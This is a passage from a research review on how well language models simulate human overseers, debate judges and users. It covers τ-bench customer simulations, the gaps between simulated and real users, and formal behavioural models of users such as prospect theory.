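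Their method regularly updates the reference model during training and clips each text fragment's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. In instruction-following tests, a model trained this way on a fixed set of old answers learned as well as models trained on a constant supply of new ones. With one training objective, using the old answers was more than six times faster.

The evidence about human perception is even weaker here. A reward model labelled the data, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, not from the clipping that represents distorted probabilities. The method also helped in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they distort the probabilities of monetary outcomes, because they consider the distortion for text intractable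 to measure over so many possible outputs. A direct test seems feasible, at least for binary ratings. Researchers could fit the reference point and loss aversion to some of an overseer's ratings and see whether the fitted values predict the rest better than the standard formula does.

### Language models as judges

Some oversight methods are meant for questions that the overseer can't answer alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer that may be wrong. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used such a model but warns that it may not replicate human judgement where the judge's prior beliefs matter. Human evaluators usually have such beliefs, but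 according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), research on oversight has rarely examined them.

Two earlier comparisons found different gaps between human and model judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate than language models under every method, and debate helped them more than consultancy did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged 70.1 percent of claims correctly after a debate. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B scored nearly the same without personas (69.8 and 70.7 percent), and models with human-like personas did significantly better. The persona judges are therefore promising overseers, but their higher accuracy makes them poor stand-ins for human ones. Matching human accuracy wouldn't be enough to make a model a good stand-in either, because two judges can both be right 70 percent of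 the time and make different mistakes.

The most direct comparison is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The five experiments involved 507 people. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, and half with a true one. Each person chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

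The language models judged the same topics, either with no belief instruction or with an instruction to hold a true or false general belief. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 52 | 51 |
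| GPT-5.2, assigned beliefs | 52 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, assigned beliefs | 54 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned beliefs | 50 | 60 |

The result depends on which model simulates the judge. A researcher who used only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate doesn't help, while one who used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs would have found a significant benefit, though a smaller one than people showed. The human figures are not very precise either, since the percentages imply that only 92 people judged in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition, where accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but a rough calculation suggests that the difference in final accuracy between the two groups is not.

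Without assigned beliefs, the models were poor stand-ins for people because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Assigning beliefs lowered their average accuracy before debate to about 50 percent, but accuracy depended heavily on whether the assigned belief was true. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 percent of the time when told to hold a true belief and 13 percent when told to hold a false one. Debate moved its answers slightly further toward the assigned beliefs, changing these figures to 93 and 8 percent.

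It's unclear whether this measures persistence in a belief or obedience to the prompt. The prompt told the judges to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have followed the first instruction over the second. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this. In smaller open models, they also combined the prompt with a demographic persona and a change to the activations. With this combination, 79 percent of initial choices fit the assigned belief. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of these models, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent even without an assigned belief.

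Groups of human and model judges also differed. When people's votes were weighted by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 53 to 55 percent. When the copies discussed the case, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority, and they were more likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models with different personas, where it rose from 58 to 64 percent. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different personas.

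Simulated overseers may also lack human biases that nobody thought to assign to them. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the models' loss aversion was between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. If loss aversion is the only distortion, anyone whose loss aversion is below 1.5 accepts a coin flip that wins 15 or loses 10. Most of these models would accept it, while a typical human overseer would refuse. A training method tested only on the models' feedback would therefore seem safe from an error that human feedback would cause.

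### What the games imply for overseers

Evidence from games suggests that a model's resemblance to people in one task is a poor guide to its resemblance in another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Each pair consists of a base model and a version trained further on human preferences. In bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the further-trained version did. The further-trained version predicted people better in one-shot textbook games, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games.

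Shapira and colleagues suggest that training on preferences moves a model towards how people should behave in theory. This helps the simulation where people roughly follow the theory and hurts it where they retaliate, return favours or adapt to what has happened. A judge who reads several rounds of argument or questions a consultant is also responding to a history, and simulated judges are usually preference-trained models, so base models would be worth testing as judges. This is only an analogy, though, because a judge is trying to find the truth and has no payoff to bargain over.

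Researchers can't take parameter values for a simulated overseer from the games. Depth of reasoning fitted to the 11–20 game doesn't carry over reliably even to other games. Loss aversion fitted to coin flips applies to sums of money, and no study has established what counts as a loss to someone rating an essay or a block of code. Researchers would have to estimate these parameters from overseers' own judgements. They would also have to record what each overseer thought the AI system had done, to distinguish a bias from a false belief.

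## Modelling the people who use AI systems

Most people who deal with an AI system use it rather than oversee it. They ask for something, answer its questions and give up if it takes too long. Developers need thousands of such conversations to test or train an assistant, but recruiting people for them is slow and expensive, so many use simulated users, language models that play the customer or conversation partner. They give the model a goal and often a persona, have it talk to the assistant, and score the outcome.

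If simulated users are clearer or more patient than real ones, an assistant tested on them will seem better than it is. An assistant trained on them may also learn to serve the simulated users better than real ones.

### A simulated customer in τ-bench

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests customer service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The simulated customer receives an instruction with this goal and the customer's constraints. The agent receives the airline's rules and tools for searching and changing a database of bookings. It can't see the customer's instruction, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. At the end, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent's messages included all the required information. The agent's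 score is the share of tasks that pass.

The score therefore depends on the customer as well as the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nine points could easily reverse the ranking of two agents.

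### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three separate groups of people each covering the whole set. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent.

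The conversations differed in many ways. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's turns (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

A real customer might begin by asking for help with "a return under Sarah", whereas simulated customers tended to give the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent did not have to ask for them. Real customers also blamed the agent when things went wrong, while simulated ones politely tried something else.

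Zhou and colleagues score each feature by comparing the model's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness. An index combines scores like this one with the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index, while human groups compared with one another scored 92.7. The formula compares only overall rates, so the index doesn't measure whether a simulator reproduces the differences between customers. A model that made every simulated customer polite in exactly 15.3 percent of turns would get full marks for politeness, although some real customers are always polite and others never are.

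Simulating users distorted the agent's measured success less than it distorted the conversations. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, success rates differed on average by 8 percentage points between the human groups, about 10 between people and GPT-4o, and 17 between people and GPT-5.1. Simulating users with GPT-4o thus gave almost as good an estimate of the agent's success as a second sample of people would have, even though GPT-4o talked very differently from people.

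Prompting did not close the gap. In a small trial on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5 mini with a persona based on the study's own findings made some of its behaviour more human-like, but the model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. This selection fixed the simulated average at 50 percent, and the agent's success rate with the American participants was close to it, at 45.2 percent. The match was worse at individual success rates. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the Americans on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time.

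Chance probably explains some of this pattern. An agent with a 20 percent chance of passing a task will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task would then count as impossible. Running the same simulated customer again on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the mismatch was due to the selection.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Testing an agent with a single simulated customer can't show that it works much better for some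 people than for others.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people to the user alone and 24 percent to the agent alone. With the simulated customer, the figures were 40 and 49 percent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes and overlook its failure to cope with customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

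Simulated users are also more easily satisfied. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher, on scales with three to five options. The benchmark's automatic check also disagreed with people, who judged 71 percent of the failed conversations to be successful and 33 percent of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither the check nor people's judgement is a perfect standard. A customer, for example, can't see the database and may be happy with a wrong booking.

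Simulated users also show less frustration than real people outside customer service. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares what people and simulated users said to an assistant while carrying out tasks in interactive worlds. Frustration or hostility appeared in 3.2 percent of human utterances and 0.1 percent of simulated ones, though the human figure is imprecise because it represents about five utterances out of 154. The gap was larger for announcing the next action, which simulated users did in 23.8 percent of utterances and people in 1.3 percent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) used about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains and likewise found that simulated users tend not to reproduce the misunderstandings and other friction that real users cause. Their realism varied by domain.

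### Training assistants on simulated users

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes the excessive cooperation to the models' training. Developers train chatbots to be good assistants, so the chatbots write clear, well-organised messages even when playing a customer. The paper's alternative is UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this matters for the assistant. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small, three-billion-weight assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. Some copies trained with a chatbot told to play a user, and one trained with the same chatbot fine-tuned on real users' messages. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, first in an automated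 test based on real conversations and then according to human judges.

| Simulated user during training | Wins in automated test (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot playing a user | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9 | not tested |
| The same, with personas | 61.3 | not tested |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

The 283 human judges each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. Training an assistant with the role-playing chatbot had no detectable benefit for the judges, even though it had raised the assistant's score with that chatbot from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant had adapted to the chatbot it was trained with, and it scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator.

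Increasing the fine-tuned simulator's size from 14 billion to 32 billion weights raised the assistant's wins in the automated test from 68.4 to 75.0 percent, but larger role-playing chatbots brought no significant improvement. The gains were concentrated in open-ended work such as creative writing. The fine-tuned simulator and the simplest role-playing chatbot did not differ significantly in maths or programming.

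These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose index scored UserLM-8b at 62.0, below most general-purpose models. The conflict is probably due to differences between the tasks. A simulated τ-bench customer has to sound like a real user but also follow a detailed instruction and give the right order numbers, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The simulated users of Suh and colleagues had only a general aim, such as shortening a text, so sounding like a real user mattered more than precision.

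### What people expect of an AI

How people treat an AI system depends on what they believe about it, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* describes an experiment in which 72 students played a three-player beauty contest, where the target is two thirds of the average guess, for a prize of £3. They played once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed zero, the Nash equilibrium, was 4.2 percent against people and 15.3 percent against the models.

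Half of the students guessed lower against the models, but more than a third guessed higher. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said the models would reason their way to it or know the game. Four expected cooperation, since everybody would share the prize if they all chose zero. This reason is odd because players would split the prize if they all chose the same number, whatever it was, and sharing the prize does not make it larger.

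The paper attributes much of the shift to students who had shown that they could solve the two-player version. The evidence for this is thin. The paper counts this group as 12 people in one place and 17 in another, and the difference between the group and the other students is just short of statistical significance. Everybody also played the models after playing people, so some of the change may come from practice. Without the one session in which the human version came first, the difference in mean guesses drops from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer significant.

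The students overestimated their opponents, since both models had chosen 50. The mistake did not make them lose, because when two players choose 50, any lower guess by the third wins, including zero. People may therefore keep a wrong belief about an AI system for a long time if nothing corrects it.

In the cognitive hierarchy, a player's guess depends on the levels of reasoning they expect from others. A model of these students would need separate expectations for people and for AI systems. A prompt that assigns a simulated user one depth of reasoning for all opponents would not reproduce how the students' guesses change with the type of opponent.

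People also form beliefs about what an AI can do from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations for one question after seeing whether another was answered correctly. The changes were regular enough for a language-processing model to predict.

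These expectations matter because people use them to decide when to rely on a system. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Using the system is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 90 percent of the time. People use a weak model for little because they can see its mistakes. A stronger model may earn their trust by answering difficult questions, then fail on one they assume is easier. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are heavily penalized, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a smaller one on the questions people choose to give it. Newer models may have different weaknesses, but they can be tested the same way, by weighting each question by how likely people are to rely on the model for it.

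### Promises and persuasion over repeated rounds

Beliefs also change with experience. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used records of 42 Chinese students who played a game like the prisoner's dilemma, six rounds with each of five GPT-4o agents. The prompts gave each agent a different personality. Before each choice, the student could chat with the agent, and often promised to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted the student's choice.

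The students' earlier choices predicted the next one well, and adding the chat did not improve the predictions overall. With the chat, accuracy rose from 76 to 95 percent when students kept their word, but fell from 65 to 17 percent when they broke it. The clearest errors came when a student announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. Models given only past choices estimated a 13 percent chance that the student would do what they said. Adding the chat raised this estimate to 69 percent, but students did what they said only 40 percent of the time. An accurate update would have multiplied the odds by about 4.5, but the models multiplied them by about 15.

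A simple record fixed the average. When the prompt listed what the student had said and then done in each earlier round, the prediction fell from 69 to 40 percent. The models also failed to notice how much the agent mattered. Students cooperated in 71 percent of rounds with the agreeable agent and 55 percent with the extraverted one, but the predictions were 65 and 63 percent. (The agents' choices differed as well as their manner, so personality may not be the cause.)

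A persuasion game reverses the roles, so the person must decide whether to trust the other side. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2026), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues study a game in which a travel agent, played by a program, picks one written review of a hotel to show a customer. The customer accepts or declines the hotel, and gains from accepting only if it is good. The game repeats for several rounds. One kind of agent always shows a flattering review, while another shows reviews that reflect the hotel's quality.

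Bayes' rule explains why the same review can lead to different choices. Suppose half of all hotels are good. An honest agent praises only good ones, a greedy agent praises them all, and the customer believes with probability q that the agent is honest. After a flattering review, the probability that the hotel is good is

p(good) = 1 / (2 − q)

At q = 0.9 this is 91 percent. If a praised hotel turns out to be bad, q drops to zero, and the next flattering review leaves the customer with even odds. A simulated customer that responds only to the wording of the review would accept in both cases.

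Shapira and colleagues did not fit this formula, but their results support its main point. They had language models play the customer, then trained a simpler program on the simulated choices to predict real ones. With enough simulated players, this program predicted people's choices slightly better than one trained on the available human data. It did best when past rounds influenced the simulated customers as they influence people, and worse when the simulated customers saw only the last one or two rounds. The practical advantage is small, since all seven methods compared were right between 77.5 and 80.1 percent of the time. Programs trained only on simulated choices also gave much less accurate estimates of their own certainty, but adding human choices to the training data corrected this.

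### Formal models inside simulated users

*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that language models may have learned about patience or satisfaction without having the data to reproduce how these change in people. It calls for combining language models with explicit models of memory, attention and decision-making. Few researchers have tried this, and the results so far are mixed.

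Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, gave simulated users a formula for patience. Their assistant asks questions about a picture the user wants before having it generated. The number of questions p that a user will answer, out of a maximum of B, follows

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α, with α = 1.5

With α above 1, users are more likely to stop late than early. Pranav M R and colleagues chose the value of α by judgement, then had 76 people describe pictures to the assistant, with up to 15 questions per picture. The formula predicts an average of about 9.5 answers for 15 questions, but people gave an average of 3.9. An α of about 0.3 would match the observed average, and would make stopping early more likely than stopping late.

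A better value of α would not be enough, because people's patience depended on the questions they were asked. They answered 4.9 questions from the untrained assistant but 2.8 from the trained one, whose questions were more useful. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, so people may have tired of them sooner. A rule in which users keep answering as long as the expected benefit of another answer exceeds the effort would allow for both explanations, but nobody has fitted such a rule to these data.

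The formula did not help in training either. An assistant trained on impatient simulated users recovered 65.9 percent of the missing details, while one trained on users who answered everything recovered 69.1 percent. The second assistant then helped real people get closer to the picture they wanted. Simulated users can evidently be useful for teaching an assistant what to ask even if they don't stop answering when real people would.

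*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate simulated user, with a written record of its beliefs, desires, intentions and mood. When the assistant tries to persuade the simulated user, a language model proposes a change to this record, and fixed rules based on two psychological theories of persuasion limit the change. A question or a friendly remark can affect only the mood. These limits should prevent the simulated user from giving in without a reason.

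In tests, the simulated user conceded more as the arguments or offers became stronger. In price negotiations, for example, its average concession rose from 0.23 to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 as the buyer moved from no offer to the full price. Language models also judged its replies more natural than those of three prompted alternatives. But these tests did not compare it with real users, who might concede sooner, later or not at all. Ma and colleagues leave calibration on human conversations to future work.

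*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) examines whether GPT models show familiar human biases when they make choices during a conversation. It tests the models' own behaviour and does not use a formal theory to constrain it.

No one seems to have tested level-k reasoning, quantal response, prospect theory or experience-weighted attraction in simulated users. Each makes a prediction that researchers could test with existing kinds of conversation. Under prospect theory, for example, a customer who expects a full refund should treat a partial one as a loss and resist it more than a customer who expects nothing, even if both receive the same amount. Researchers could vary the expected refund in a τ-bench task, estimate loss aversion from one group of real customers, and see whether a simulated user with that level of loss aversion predicts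 when another group complains, accepts or leaves.
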